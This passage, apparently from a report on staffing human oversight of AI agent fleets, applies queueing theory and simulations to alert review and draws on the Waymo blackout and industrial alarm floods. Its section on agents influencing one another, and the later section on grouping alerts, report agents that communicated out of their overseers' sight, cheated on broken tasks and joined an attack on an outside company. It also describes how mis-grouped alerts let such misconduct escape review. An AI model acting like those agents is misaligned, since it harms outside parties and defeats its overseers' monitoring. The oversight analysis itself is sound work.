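                return the task to the planned queue
            if the item is an alert: log clock - arrival time
            schedule the finish
    log alerts still waiting and unfinished tasks past their deadlines
    drop the warm-up period; save the late share
report the mean late share and its confidence interval
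```

With constant rates and no planned work, this program should reproduce the Erlang C results, a mean wait of 2.1 minutes and 6.7% of alerts late. If it doesn't, the code has a bug.

Small choices in the code can affect the result. In *PixSim*, an analyst whose shift ends finishes the case in hand, and waiting alerts stay in the queue for the next shift. At the end of the run, the program counts unresolved alerts as expired if their time window has passed and excludes the rest. This is reasonable when queues are short, but in an overloaded team the excluded alerts may be among those with the longest waits, and excluding them would make the average wait look shorter than it is.

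Review times in *PixSim* follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. The median is 6 minutes but the mean is about 7.2, so a planner who used the median as the handling time would underestimate the load by a sixth. The baseline team has six analysts and enough work to keep five busy, a utilisation of 83%, which is slightly above the 80% that the paper states. Another scenario cuts the team to three, which leaves at least 40% of the work undone whatever the dispatch rule. The paper acknowledges that the review times are assumptions with no public source, so its waits illustrate the method more than they describe any real fraud team.

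### Dispatch rules and interruption

Reviewing alerts in order of arrival is easy to program but poor for safety when a few alerts carry most of the risk. Suppose the monitor labels one alert in ten as urgent, and reviewers take urgent alerts first but finish any review already under way. With eight seats, the mean wait falls from 2.1 minutes to 0.6 for urgent alerts and rises to 2.3 for the rest. On average, fewer than one of the roughly 500 urgent alerts each week would wait more than ten minutes.

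This greatly improves safety without adding staff, but it depends on correct labels, because a serious alert labeled routine now waits slightly longer than before. Prioritizing alerts also doesn't add review capacity. If both types take equally long to review, the average wait across all alerts stays the same.

Other rules use deadlines or skills. *Dynamic Scheduling and Workforce Assignment in Open Source Software Development* (Xi, Xu and Son, 2020) simulates a software community that schedules incoming projects. The project with the earlier deadline goes first, unless the two deadlines are less than a week apart and the one due later has higher priority. An alert team could use the same rule with a threshold of minutes instead of a week. If reviewers' skills differ, a sensible rule gives each alert to the least specialised reviewer who can handle it, which keeps the experts free for alerts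 that nobody else can take.

The interruption rule determines whether alerts or planned work is delayed. Suppose seven reviewers are busy with alerts and the eighth begins a one-hour audit at 9:00. An alert arrives at 9:10, and the next of the seven will be free at 9:16. If the audit can't be interrupted, the alert waits six minutes and the audit ends at 10:00. If it can, the auditor starts on the alert immediately, returns to the audit at 9:22, and finishes it at 10:12, or later if they need time to refocus.

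### Warm-up, number of runs and confidence intervals

A simulation usually starts with an empty queue, so its first alerts wait less than later ones. If the team works around the clock, these early results make the average wait too low. Planners usually correct this with a *warm-up*, an initial period that they simulate but leave out of the results. To choose its length, they average the backlog over many runs, plot it against time and discard everything before the curve levels off. A team that starts each morning with an empty queue needs no warm-up, because the simulation starts the same way as its real day.

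Busy teams need a much longer warm-up. For a queue with random arrivals and exponential handling times, the slowest part of the initial bias fades over a time of roughly

1 ÷ (√capacity − √arrival rate)²

With eight seats, capacity is 40 reviews an hour and the result is 1.4 hours, so discarding the first day is more than enough. If planned work cuts capacity to 32, the result is 31 hours. A one-day warm-up would then be far too short, and simulating a single shift would make the team look much better than it is.

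One run isn't enough either, even though a simulated week of the running example has about 5,040 alerts. Late alerts come in clusters, because one long queue can make twenty alerts late in a row. As a result, the late share varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.35 if the waits were independent. Weeks with 3% or 10% late are normal for a team whose long-run average is 6.7%.

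For *n* independent runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the 95% confidence interval is

*m* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *t* is about 2.26 for ten runs and approaches 1.96 for many. Ten simulated weeks pin down the late share to within about 1.3 points, just enough to tell 6.7% from the 5% in the company's target. A hundred weeks narrow that to about 0.4.

More runs make the average more precise but do not reduce the variation between real weeks. A company with eight seats would meet its 5% target by luck in about one week in six. A manager who saw one such week might conclude that the team was large enough, so the planner should report the spread of weekly results as well as the interval around their mean.

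Forbus and Berleant warn that even a trained modeller can find it hard to tell an effect from statistical noise. Xi and colleagues give a good example of how to report a comparison between two methods. They ran their model ten times for 30 projects and 46 developers. Projects waited 80.1 ± 12.4 days on average under a first-come rule and 49.4 ± 11.9 days under their own method. The intervals do not overlap, and their method did better in nine of the ten runs. If the difference had been half as large, ten runs would have left considerable doubt. It also helps to test both versions of a team on the same simulated alerts, so that neither looks better only because it received fewer of them.

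### Scheduling work that is known in advance

Planned work also has its own models. A *task-scheduling model* takes a list of tasks, each with a duration, a required skill and perhaps a deadline. It also takes a calendar for each worker and *precedence* rules, which specify the tasks that must finish before others can start. An optimisation program then searches for the schedule that minimises lateness or cost without giving anyone two tasks at once.

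A weekly audit in the running example might begin with one hour to draw a sample of closed alerts. Two reviewers then check the sample separately for four hours each, a senior reviewer spends two hours settling their disagreements, and someone spends three hours writing a report. The audit takes 14 hours of work but at least ten hours from start to finish, because only the two checks can run at the same time. If the report is due at 5 p.m. on Friday and everyone works from 9 to 5, the sample has to be ready and both checks started by 4 p.m. on Thursday.

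Work on alerts can't be scheduled in advance because nobody knows when they will come. In *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2020) contrast security alerts, which keep arriving during the shift, with the jobs in job-shop scheduling, the standard theory for assigning jobs to machines in a factory. Factories generally have complete information about their jobs beforehand.

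Their solution is to collect alerts into batches. At the start of each hour, a program assigns the previous hour's alerts to on-demand analysts, who differ in speed, error rate and price. An exact optimisation took hours or days, which is too slow for an hourly decision. A two-step version first decides how many analysts of each level to hire and then picks individuals. It took less than a second on average, and the analysts it chose cost within 1% of the exact solution. Batching suits a contract with a completion time of several hours, but it would be too slow for the company in the running example. If alerts arrive evenly through the hour, five out of six wait more than ten minutes to be assigned.

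The other approach is to revise the plan as events occur. *Cognitive Coordination of Global Service Delivery* (Varshney, Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) describes such a system at IBM, which split large software projects into packets of work and sent them to centres around the world. At each step, the program plans a fixed period ahead and carries out only the first part of the plan, then plans again using the latest information about new requests, changed tasks and absent workers. Frequent small updates match tasks to workers quickly, while a slower calculation periodically rebuilds the entire schedule.

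Varshney and colleagues did not let new work interrupt a task in progress, because interruptions made the system less efficient and less robust. They also kept changes to the near future small so that people would know what they were doing next. Both choices make sense for software tasks that last days, but less so for an alert that needs an answer in ten minutes. The paper reports a 10–15% gain in efficiency over manual planning, but this is the developers' own early finding, and greater efficiency doesn't necessarily mean shorter waits.

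A team can also reserve part of its calendar for unplanned work. The reserve has to include the safety margin from the queueing formulas, because with six seats for an alert load of six, the backlog would grow without limit.

### One day in five for planned work

Suppose audits, training and reports take 20% of the time in the eight seats, or 12.8 hours of each eight-hour shift. This comes on top of the leave and breaks that were already part of the estimate of 5.6 people per seat. If the company puts the planned work in fixed calendar blocks, 6.4 seats remain for a load of 6:

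utilisation = 6 ÷ (8 × 0.8) = 94%

The blocks leave capacity for 32 reviews an hour, only two more than the number of alerts that arrive. Erlang C strictly applies only to whole numbers of seats, but interpolating between six and seven gives a mean wait of about 25 minutes, with nearly 60% of alerts waiting longer than ten minutes. The number of people on alerts would alternate between six and seven, and the team would have no spare capacity when it was six. A backlog of 20 alerts would take ten hours to clear on average.

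If alerts can interrupt planned work and switching between them takes no time, all eight seats are available for alerts, as if there were no planned work. The mean wait returns to 2.1 minutes, and a backlog of 20 takes two hours to clear. Planned work gets the remaining time, which averages 16 hours a shift. It needs only 12.8 hours, but the remaining time varies so much that in roughly one shift in five, some planned work slips to the next shift.

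A third policy lets reviewers finish their current piece of planned work before they turn to a waiting alert. The table assumes that pieces of planned work take 12 minutes on average, arrive at random, and always have lower priority than alerts.

| Policy (invented example) | Mean alert wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar blocks | about 25 minutes | about 59% | on time |
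| Finish the piece in hand, then take alerts | 5.1 minutes | 16% | each piece waits 1.7 hours |
| Alerts interrupt at once | 2.1 minutes | 6.7% | each piece waits 1.9 hours, including interruptions |

Most of the improvement comes from abandoning the fixed blocks, so that reviewers do planned work when few alerts are waiting and return to alerts when the queue grows. Interrupting planned work immediately adds a smaller gain. The middle policy, in which reviewers first finish their current piece of planned work, performs better here than it would with longer tasks because each piece takes only 12 minutes. Alerts would wait much longer for a reviewer in the middle of a two-hour audit, so a team that uses this policy should split its planned work into short pieces.

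The table doesn't show how often immediate interruption breaks up planned work. If planned work is always waiting, up to 19 alerts an hour pull somebody away from it, so reviewers writing a report could be interrupted as often as once for every six minutes of work. Reviewers would also be busy 95% of the time, which few people can sustain. The postponed work includes the audits that show whether reviews are good, so if managers put off every audit in busy weeks, the team learns least about its reviews when they are most likely to be hurried.

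Fixed blocks of planned work can work if they are scheduled for when fewer alerts arrive, but only up to a point. With 36 alerts an hour by day and 24 by night, doing all planned work at night would occupy 3.2 of the eight seats. That would leave 4.8 seats for an alert load of 4.8, again with no spare capacity. To keep eight seats on alerts at all times and still do the same amount of planned work in blocks, the company would need 9.6 seats, which would take about nine more employees.

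A practical compromise is to protect a block of planned work until the backlog of alerts reaches a set length, then call people back to handle them. The right trigger depends on shifts, skills and task lengths, and the formulas give no simple answer for that combination. A simulation can compare a trigger of three waiting alerts with one of six in a few minutes of computing.

### Simulations of security operations teams

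Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2018) studied this compromise in detail in *Dynamic Optimization of the Level of Operational Effectiveness of a CSOC*. They modelled a cybersecurity operations centre (CSOC) with help from managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, uses the same simulation and reproduces its set-up.

Analysts spend 80% of their effort on alerts. The rest goes to reports, training and writing signatures, which are the patterns that detection software looks for. At this level of effort, the team can inspect 1,920 alerts an hour, and 1,919 arrive. The researchers say centres usually set the two rates this close together because a wider gap would leave analysts idle. When alerts surge or staff are absent, managers first use the remaining 20% of the analysts' time, then some of their own, and finally call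 in off-duty analysts.

The first of these reserves is large, since putting everyone on alerts full-time raises capacity from 1,920 to 2,400 alerts an hour. The centre considers an average time to analysis of up to one hour ideal and anything over four hours unacceptable. In the model, one hour corresponds to a normal queue of 1,175 alerts and four hours to 4,350. At full effort, the team could reduce the queue from 4,350 to 1,175 in about seven hours if alerts returned to their normal rate, but nobody would write reports or signatures during that time.

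The study itself pairs one hour with 1,175 waiting alerts, but by Little's law, that many alerts at 1,919 an hour correspond to a wait of only about 37 minutes. Its claim that the centre reaches its normal state within a few days also looks doubtful for a plain queue with these rates. With spare capacity of one alert an hour, such a queue would take months to settle at its long-run average of about 960 alerts, and would hold fewer than 300 three days after starting empty. The difference may be due to the absences and other disruptions in the simulation, which lengthen the queue. If a team copied the rates without the reserves, its backlog would drift for most of the year.

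Running at 99.9% of normal capacity is tolerable only because each inspection is so short. Ten extra analysts add 2,400 inspections an hour, so each inspection takes 15 seconds. It is a quick first look to decide whether an alert needs a proper investigation. With the 6.4 seats in the running example, the mean wait at the same utilisation would be about 60 hours, because their reviews take 48 times as long. An AI oversight team should therefore copy the centre's order of reserves but not its utilisation.

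Shah and colleagues ran 500 simulations, each covering two weeks because the centre changes its staffing every two weeks. Managers had a budget of 28,800 extra inspections per fortnight, equal to 120 hours of analyst time, and had to call in each extra analyst for at least 15 minutes. The researchers reported the worst run as well as the share of hours in each band of delay. This is a good way to report results for a safety team, because an average over 500 runs can hide one in which the backlog got out of control.

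An earlier study, *Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also combined a fixed team with on-call analysts. It measures risk as the share of significant alerts that nobody examines thoroughly. The mixed team kept this share lower and steadier from day to day than a fixed team sized for the daily average. However, the mixed team had extra people when it needed them, so the comparison is better evidence for having a reserve than for the algorithm that decides when to use it.

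### Teams that mix projects and tickets

Security analysts in these models do one kind of alert work. In *Using Hybrid System Dynamics and Discrete Event Simulations*, Enos and Herber (2024) studied a more complicated case, an IT department of about 700 people at an American healthcare provider. Its teams carry out project tasks and also respond to tickets, the department's records of faults and requests. Several hundred projects were under way, and dozens of tickets arrived each day. The model covers about six months, which is too short for hiring to help.

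The simulated team has four engineers of differing skill. Each has a personal queue, and the team shares another. Work can go back to a queue because it needs more skill than the engineer has, because something more urgent interrupts it, or because it belongs with another team. Errors in finished work produce new tickets.

Enos and Herber linked this simulation to a *system dynamics* model, which represents work as continuous flows with feedback between them. This second model includes the productivity lost when people switch between tasks and how managers respond when work falls short of the quality they want. Managers can help or apply pressure that tires people. After each run, the researchers transferred results from one model to the other by hand.

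They concluded that the queues for project work and tickets affect each other, and that the complexity grows rapidly as more people and teams interact. A planner who estimates the two separately and adds the results can therefore be too optimistic. The evidence is uneven, though, because ticket rates and times came from six months of service records, while the figures for project tasks came from interviews with department leaders. Oversight teams will probably have the same gap in their data, since their software records every alert but few people log the hours they spend on an audit.

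### One operator, several vehicles

Simulations of people who supervise several drones or vehicles differ because there are few vehicles and each one, like a stopped agent, sends no further requests while it waits for help. This limits the queue considerably. Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle *fan-out*. A simple estimate divides the time a vehicle can run alone by the time each intervention takes, and adds one. If a vehicle runs for 30 minutes on average and then needs three minutes of help, the estimate is 11.

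With 11 vehicles running, requests would come in at 22 an hour, and the operator can handle 20. Under Erlang C, the backlog would grow without limit. But waiting vehicles make no new requests, so the mean wait is about 6.4 minutes per request if the times are exponentially distributed. The operator is busy 84% of the time, and each vehicle spends about a sixth of its time stopped in the queue, which the fan-out figure of 11 does not reflect.

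The effect is negligible in the running example, where ten stopped agents out of 30,000 barely change the arrival rate. It also disappears if the AI systems keep working while they wait.

### Reviewers who come and go

López-Pintado and Dumas (2024), in *Business Process Simulation*, assign each person a probability of being available in each time slot, whereas most simulations treat a reviewer as fully available during a shift and absent outside it. For example, a person might have a 90% chance of being available on Friday from 9 to 10 a.m. and a 30% chance from 5 to 6 p.m. These probabilities are estimated from event logs, which record who did what and when. In their tests, models with probabilistic calendars reproduced the timing of real work better than models with fixed ones.

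If each of the eight reviewers is available 90% of the time and their absences are independent, six or fewer are present 19% of the time, and the team then has no spare capacity. A planner who multiplied eight by 0.9 and put the average of 7.2 seats into a formula would get a utilisation of 83%, which looks safe, and miss these periods.

López-Pintado and Dumas also give each worker a probability of taking on a second or third task while busy. Some older models count a worker who handles two tasks at once as two workers, which overstates capacity if each task then takes longer. Adding up task durations from the logs can also overstate the load on a team of multitasking reviewers. In one of López-Pintado and Dumas's examples, a worker does one task from time 5 to 8 and another from 6 to 10. The durations add up to seven units, but only five passed. An earlier method they describe corrects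 this by splitting the overlap, so the tasks are recorded as two and three units.

An accurate head count may not reveal a change in a team's capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) estimates both head count and capacity from the times at which an organisation opened and closed its software vulnerability cases. Over six years, the number of active defenders stayed between about 103 and 120, while the number of cases they could close fell from about 33 a day to 15. These results are approximate, since in one of the three periods the method estimated a capacity of 24 cases a day where a simulation gave 33. The fall in capacity is much larger than that error.

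## Alerts that arrive together

The simulations described so far can vary the roster, the length of reviews and the order of work, but they draw each alert independently of the others. This is a poor assumption for AI agents, though a fair one for a call centre, where callers' problems are usually unrelated. The 30,000 agents in the running example may all be copies of one model, with the same instructions and tools. If one copy misreads a certain error message as a sign that it needs permission, the others probably will too, and thousands may ask for permission on the morning that message starts to appear.

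Agents also share an environment, so a failed login server, a changed permission rule, a new version of the model or an update to the monitor reaches all of them within minutes. If a monitor update makes it slightly more likely to flag a harmless habit, alerts can rise across the whole fleet even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. Agents that can read one another's output may also act on it, so one agent's action can lead to alerts about many others. A *burst* is a large number of alerts in a short time, usually from a shared cause of this kind.

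### A burst of 120 alerts

Suppose a shared fault adds 120 alerts at once to the running example (the figures are again invented). At 12 minutes each, they bring 24 hours of work. The eight reviewers supply 8 hours of work every hour, and ordinary alerts take 6 of those, which leaves 2 for the burst:

time to clear = 24 reviewer-hours ÷ 2 spare reviewer-hours per hour = 12 hours

The burst also delays ordinary alerts. If reviewers work in order of arrival, an alert that comes in just after the burst has 120 others ahead of it and waits three hours. The wait for later arrivals shrinks by 15 minutes every hour. Over the 12 hours it takes to clear the backlog, reviewers start about 340 ordinary alerts more than ten minutes late, as many as in a normal week. One such burst a week would raise weekly late starts from about 340 to 770, or 15% of all alerts, and the mean wait from 2.1 minutes to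 more than 10.

The 120 alerts barely change the weekly average, because they add only 2.4% to the usual 5,040. A planner who spread them evenly over the week would enter 30.7 alerts an hour into Erlang C and get a mean wait of 2.5 minutes, with 8.3% of alerts late.

The delay from a burst also depends on how much spare capacity the team had beforehand. If the company keeps its planned work in fixed calendar blocks, the team can review only two more alerts an hour than arrive, and the same burst takes 60 hours to clear.

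Priorities protect the most serious alerts if the monitor labels them correctly. An urgent alert that goes to the front of the queue during the burst waits less than two minutes on average. But alerts from agents that fail in the same way tend to get the same label. If the monitor marks all 120 alerts as urgent, they occupy the whole team for more than three hours, and almost 90 ordinary alerts pile up behind them.

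### Measuring how clustered a stream is

The *index of dispersion* measures clustering. To calculate it, a planner counts the alerts in many windows of equal length, such as an hour, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean:

*I* = variance of the count ÷ mean count

Independent arrivals at a constant rate give an index of 1. If the running example also gets bursts of 120 alerts at random times, once a week on average, the hourly variance rises from 30 to about 116 while the mean rises only to 30.7, so the index is 3.8.

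The index can exceed 1 even when alerts don't share a fault, because alert volume can vary with the time of day. With 36 alerts an hour by day and 24 by night, the index is 2.2 even if the alerts are otherwise independent. Planners can schedule staff around this daily pattern, so they should first remove it from the index by comparing each hour only with the same hour on other days.

Two standard models generate clustered arrivals for a simulation. In a *Cox process*, the arrival rate is itself random, and all systems share it. The program might draw one multiplier for the whole fleet at the start of each day, to represent a difficult batch of tasks or a flawed update, and then generate alerts independently at the resulting rate. If *m* is the mean count and *s* is the standard deviation of the rate divided by its mean, then

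*I* = 1 + *ms*²

For 30 alerts an hour and a rate that varies by 30%, the index is 3.7. The index grows with the size of the fleet because *m* does, so at 300 alerts an hour the same 30% variation gives an index of 28. The square-root rule does not account for this. The original eight seats can only just handle a shared 30% rise in alerts, but the 67 seats that the rule gives for ten times the load cannot, and their backlog grows for as long as the rise lasts.

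In a *Hawkes process*, alerts trigger further alerts. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. Each alert temporarily raises the arrival rate by enough to produce *r* more alerts on average, and these can trigger others in turn. If *μ* alerts an hour arise spontaneously, the overall rate and the index over long windows are

rate = *μ* ÷ (1 − *r*)  and  *I* = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)²

With 15 spontaneous alerts an hour and *r* = 0.5, the total is again 30 an hour, with an index of 4. Small changes in *r* change the total a lot. The same 15 spontaneous alerts lead to a total of 37.5 an hour at *r* = 0.6 and 43 at *r* = 0.65, which is too many for eight reviewers. If *r* is 1 or more, alerts can multiply without limit until something stops the agents.

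| Stream (invented examples) | Index, hourly counts | Index, daily counts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alerts | 1 | 1 |
| 120 extra alerts at random, once a week on average | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Shared rate that varies by 30% from day to day | 3.7 | 66 |
| Each alert triggers half an alert on average | between 1 and 4 | about 4 if follow-ups come within hours |

The three clustered streams look similar in hourly counts, so it helps to compute the index for several window lengths. An index that keeps rising as the window lengthens suggests a cause that lasts for days, which is worse for a queue because the overload has time to build up.

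A rough correction for clustering is to multiply the Erlang C wait by (*I* + *v*²)/2, where *v* is the relative spread of handling times. For the weekly bursts this gives about 6 minutes, but the true wait is more than 10. The correction works better for many small clusters than for a few large ones.

Logs can also miss the bursts. If a fault occurs twice a year at random, a three-month log has about a 60% chance of containing none, in which case the index will be close to 1. A planner then needs other evidence of how alerts arrive on a bad day.

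### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis provided such evidence in December 2025. On an ordinary day, about 70 remote agents can serve some 3,000 vehicles because they answer the cars' questions instead of watching the cars, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. A car typically gets its reply within seconds.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey says the company bases staffing on the frequency of requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage. Software improvements have reduced requests per mile, so the team doesn't have to grow as fast as the traffic. This is a sensible way to forecast a normal Saturday evening, but it relies on the average number of requests and the average share that cars settle before an agent answers. A problem that affects many cars at once can increase the number of requests and reduce the share that cars settle themselves.

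On 20 December, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, they ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they stand still until they get an answer. Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

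- Around noon, the first signals went dark. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., the company began returning some cars to depots because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed.
- At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's summary appears to confuse stops with cars when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that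 some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created the backlog. The concentration matters because the same work needs more agents when it arrives in less time. If every crossing had required a minute of an agent's time, which is surely too high an estimate, the total would have been about 117 hours of work. That would have occupied about 23 agents if spread over five hours, but within a single hour it would have been too much for the 70 agents, who also had to serve every other city.

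After a car got an answer, it drove on to the next intersection, where the signal might also be dark and the car might send another request. The 120 alerts in the running example arrive once, but a blackout can keep producing requests for as long as cars drive through it. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals, and it has changed its software so that cars in a known blackout send requests less often.

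*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, identified 42 reported robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., even though Waymo had already stopped offering rides. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41. Staff also had to free stuck cars in a workable order, a constraint that a simple queue does not represent.

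Waymo's telephone line for first responders failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A planner who modelled the hotline and the car requests separately would have missed that the same event overloads both. Outside help was also scarce, because emergency operators were taking about 40% more calls than on an average day and the fire department 58% more.

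At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo representatives said that the surge in requests had delayed responses to cars and to hotline calls. They declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when the company would increase its capacity. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company did not stop earlier because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic and because Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

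Waymo's own explanation is strong evidence that the queue was overloaded, but outsiders cannot reconstruct the queue because Waymo has not published the number of requests, the waits or the staffing that evening. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later, and the fleet was somewhat smaller in December. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection when the power failed, which Waymo does not mention in its filing. If that happened, extra agents would not have helped the cars that were cut off.

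Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure appeared to lie in operational management, not in the cars' software. His view is supported by two warning signs. Traffic signals had been dark for five hours before the surge, and in June 2025 dispatchers had called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response. But the company's confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, which gave it some reason for confidence.

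Other fleets have the same weakness. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system malfunction". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. Staff may be able to reach a single failed car in five minutes, but when a hundred cars fail together, each one needs a visit.

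### Agents that influence one another

Robotaxis in a blackout react to the same event. Agents can also react to each other, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test and meant each to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

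Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company at once, whereas a statistical model that treated agents as independent, each with a small chance of attacking, would predict a few cases at a steady rate. Both kinds of clustering seem to have contributed. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible by mistake, which is a shared cause. Their messages then drew in others, as in a Hawkes process. The agents ran on several AI models, so a company cannot assume that using more than one will keep its alerts independent.

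If each of the 700 had raised one alert in the running example, the alerts would have added 140 hours of work and taken 70 hours to clear. That assumes each review takes only 12 minutes, but a burst can raise the handling time as well as the number of alerts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, all extremely long. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

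This was a single episode, in a test of hacking ability that included broken tasks, so it is not enough to estimate how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. But it does show that assuming by default that agents are independent is unsafe when they share any infrastructure.

### Alarm floods

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with bursts of alarms for decades and call them *alarm floods*. One broken pump can upset pressures, temperatures and levels throughout a plant, each with its own alarm.

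The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning. Operators kept pumping liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, until the system overflowed and the escaping cloud ignited. The inquiry by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. The alarms were too numerous and poorly prioritised, and the displays gave no clear overview of the plant.

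A few years later, an industry association of equipment users published EEMUA 191, which became a standard guide to alarm systems. It treats up to about ten alarms per operator in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, and more than 100 as clearly excessive. At Milford Haven, each operator received about 125 alarms in ten minutes.

The burst of 120 alerts in the running example gives each reviewer 15. An operator can acknowledge an alarm in seconds, but an AI alert takes 12 minutes to review, so 15 alerts are three hours of work. An AI oversight team will therefore fall behind at rates that control room operators would find comfortable. The more useful lesson from the plants is that adding staff has limits. With five more people at Milford Haven, each person would have had fewer alarms, but they might still have failed to see that one closed valve had caused many of them.

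### Grouping alerts by cause

A team can reduce the work a flood creates by grouping alerts that share a cause and making one decision for each group. If one reviewer spends an hour on the fault behind all 120 alerts and confirms that it is harmless, the team saves 23 of the 24 hours. Grouping can also make the cause easier to find. Many plant systems mark the first alarm because the later ones are often its consequences. A group can also be more serious than any single alert in it. One agent looking for a way round its restrictions may deserve a routine review, but 50 doing so through the same channel call for an immediate response.

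Grouping alerts can hide serious ones, because software usually groups them by symptom, such as a shared error message or monitor rule, and different causes can produce the same symptom. Suppose 117 of 120 alerts come from a failed server and the other three come from agents that took advantage of the outage to copy data without permission. All 120 show the same failed connection, so the software groups them together. A reviewer opens five at random, finds the server fault each time and closes the group.

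This sample has an 88% chance of containing none of the three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to open 76 of the 120 alerts, which would take 15 hours and eliminate most of the time saved. Sampling is a good way to establish the usual cause of a group, but it often misses rare exceptions. It is safer to check every alert for the specific cause, for example by confirming that each agent contacted the failed server and did nothing else unusual. Software can do most of this checking, and reviewers can open the alerts that don't fit the cause.

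Alerts from the Hugging Face attack would have been easy to group wrongly. Many of the 1,200 agents were trying to cheat on a test, a familiar problem in AI development. If a rule had merged all the agents' alerts under "cheats on a broken task", the group would have included alerts from the 700 agents that joined the attack, and anyone who closed the group as a known fault would have closed those alerts too. The team's figures would also have improved, because the dashboard would have shown a single case resolved quickly.

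Grouping alerts that have different causes can leave a serious one unread, which is much worse than wasting reviewer time by splitting alerts with the same cause into several groups. Grouping rules should therefore err towards splitting, and a group should reopen if an alert with new features joins it. Each alert also needs its own record to show later whether a person read it.

Some requests cannot be settled as a group. During the blackout, a single decision could have established for every car that the signals were dark because of a power cut, but the car or an agent still had to judge whether each intersection was clear at that moment.

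### On-call reserves

The other way to deal with 24 hours of sudden work is to bring in more people. The cybersecurity centre that Shah and colleagues modelled did this in stages, starting by taking its own analysts off planned work and ending by calling in off-duty staff.

Suppose the company in the running example has ten reviewers on call who can start within an hour. The backlog is 110 when they arrive. Eighteen people can then review 90 alerts an hour, 60 more than come in, so the queue clears about 2.8 hours after the burst instead of 12. Doubling the reserve to 20 would cut this to two hours, but a reserve of any size can't help during the first hour, before its reviewers start.

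To match ten on-call reviewers using only permanent staff, the company would need 15 seats, seven more than it has. At 5.6 people per seat, that is 39 extra employees who would have little to do between bursts. The on-call reserve is much cheaper, but if each person is on call one week in four, keeping ten available at all times takes 40 trained people, nearly all of the 45 staff who fill the eight existing seats.

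A one-hour call-out suits AI agents that stop and wait. It would have been little help to Waymo, which suspended service 55 minutes after its surge in requests began at about 5 p.m. A robotaxi company needs people who can answer within minutes, which in practice means staff already at work on something else. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it can deploy additional human agents when needed and that its four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, can take over each other's work. This protects the company if one centre fails, but it doesn't add staff when requests surge, because all four centres draw on the same pool of agents.

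Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the San Francisco hearing, concluded that Waymo must be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly called for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Neither says how many staff would be needed, which is hard to estimate without knowing how large the failure might be.

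The reserve must also be available when the shared cause occurs. If a failed login server triggers the alerts, it may also keep the on-call reviewers from logging in. A company that borrows reviewers from its security team will find them busy if a security incident causes the burst. Call-out tests on quiet days will not reveal either problem.

### Staffing for scenarios

Planners who cannot estimate how often bursts happen can still ask how the team would handle a burst of a given size. For AI agents, a natural measure of size is the share of the fleet that raises an alert at once. The table assumes that each affected agent raises one alert and that ordinary alerts continue at 30 an hour.

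| Share of the 30,000 agents affected (invented) | Alerts at once | Time to clear with 8 seats | Seats to clear in 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 120 | 12 hours | 12 |
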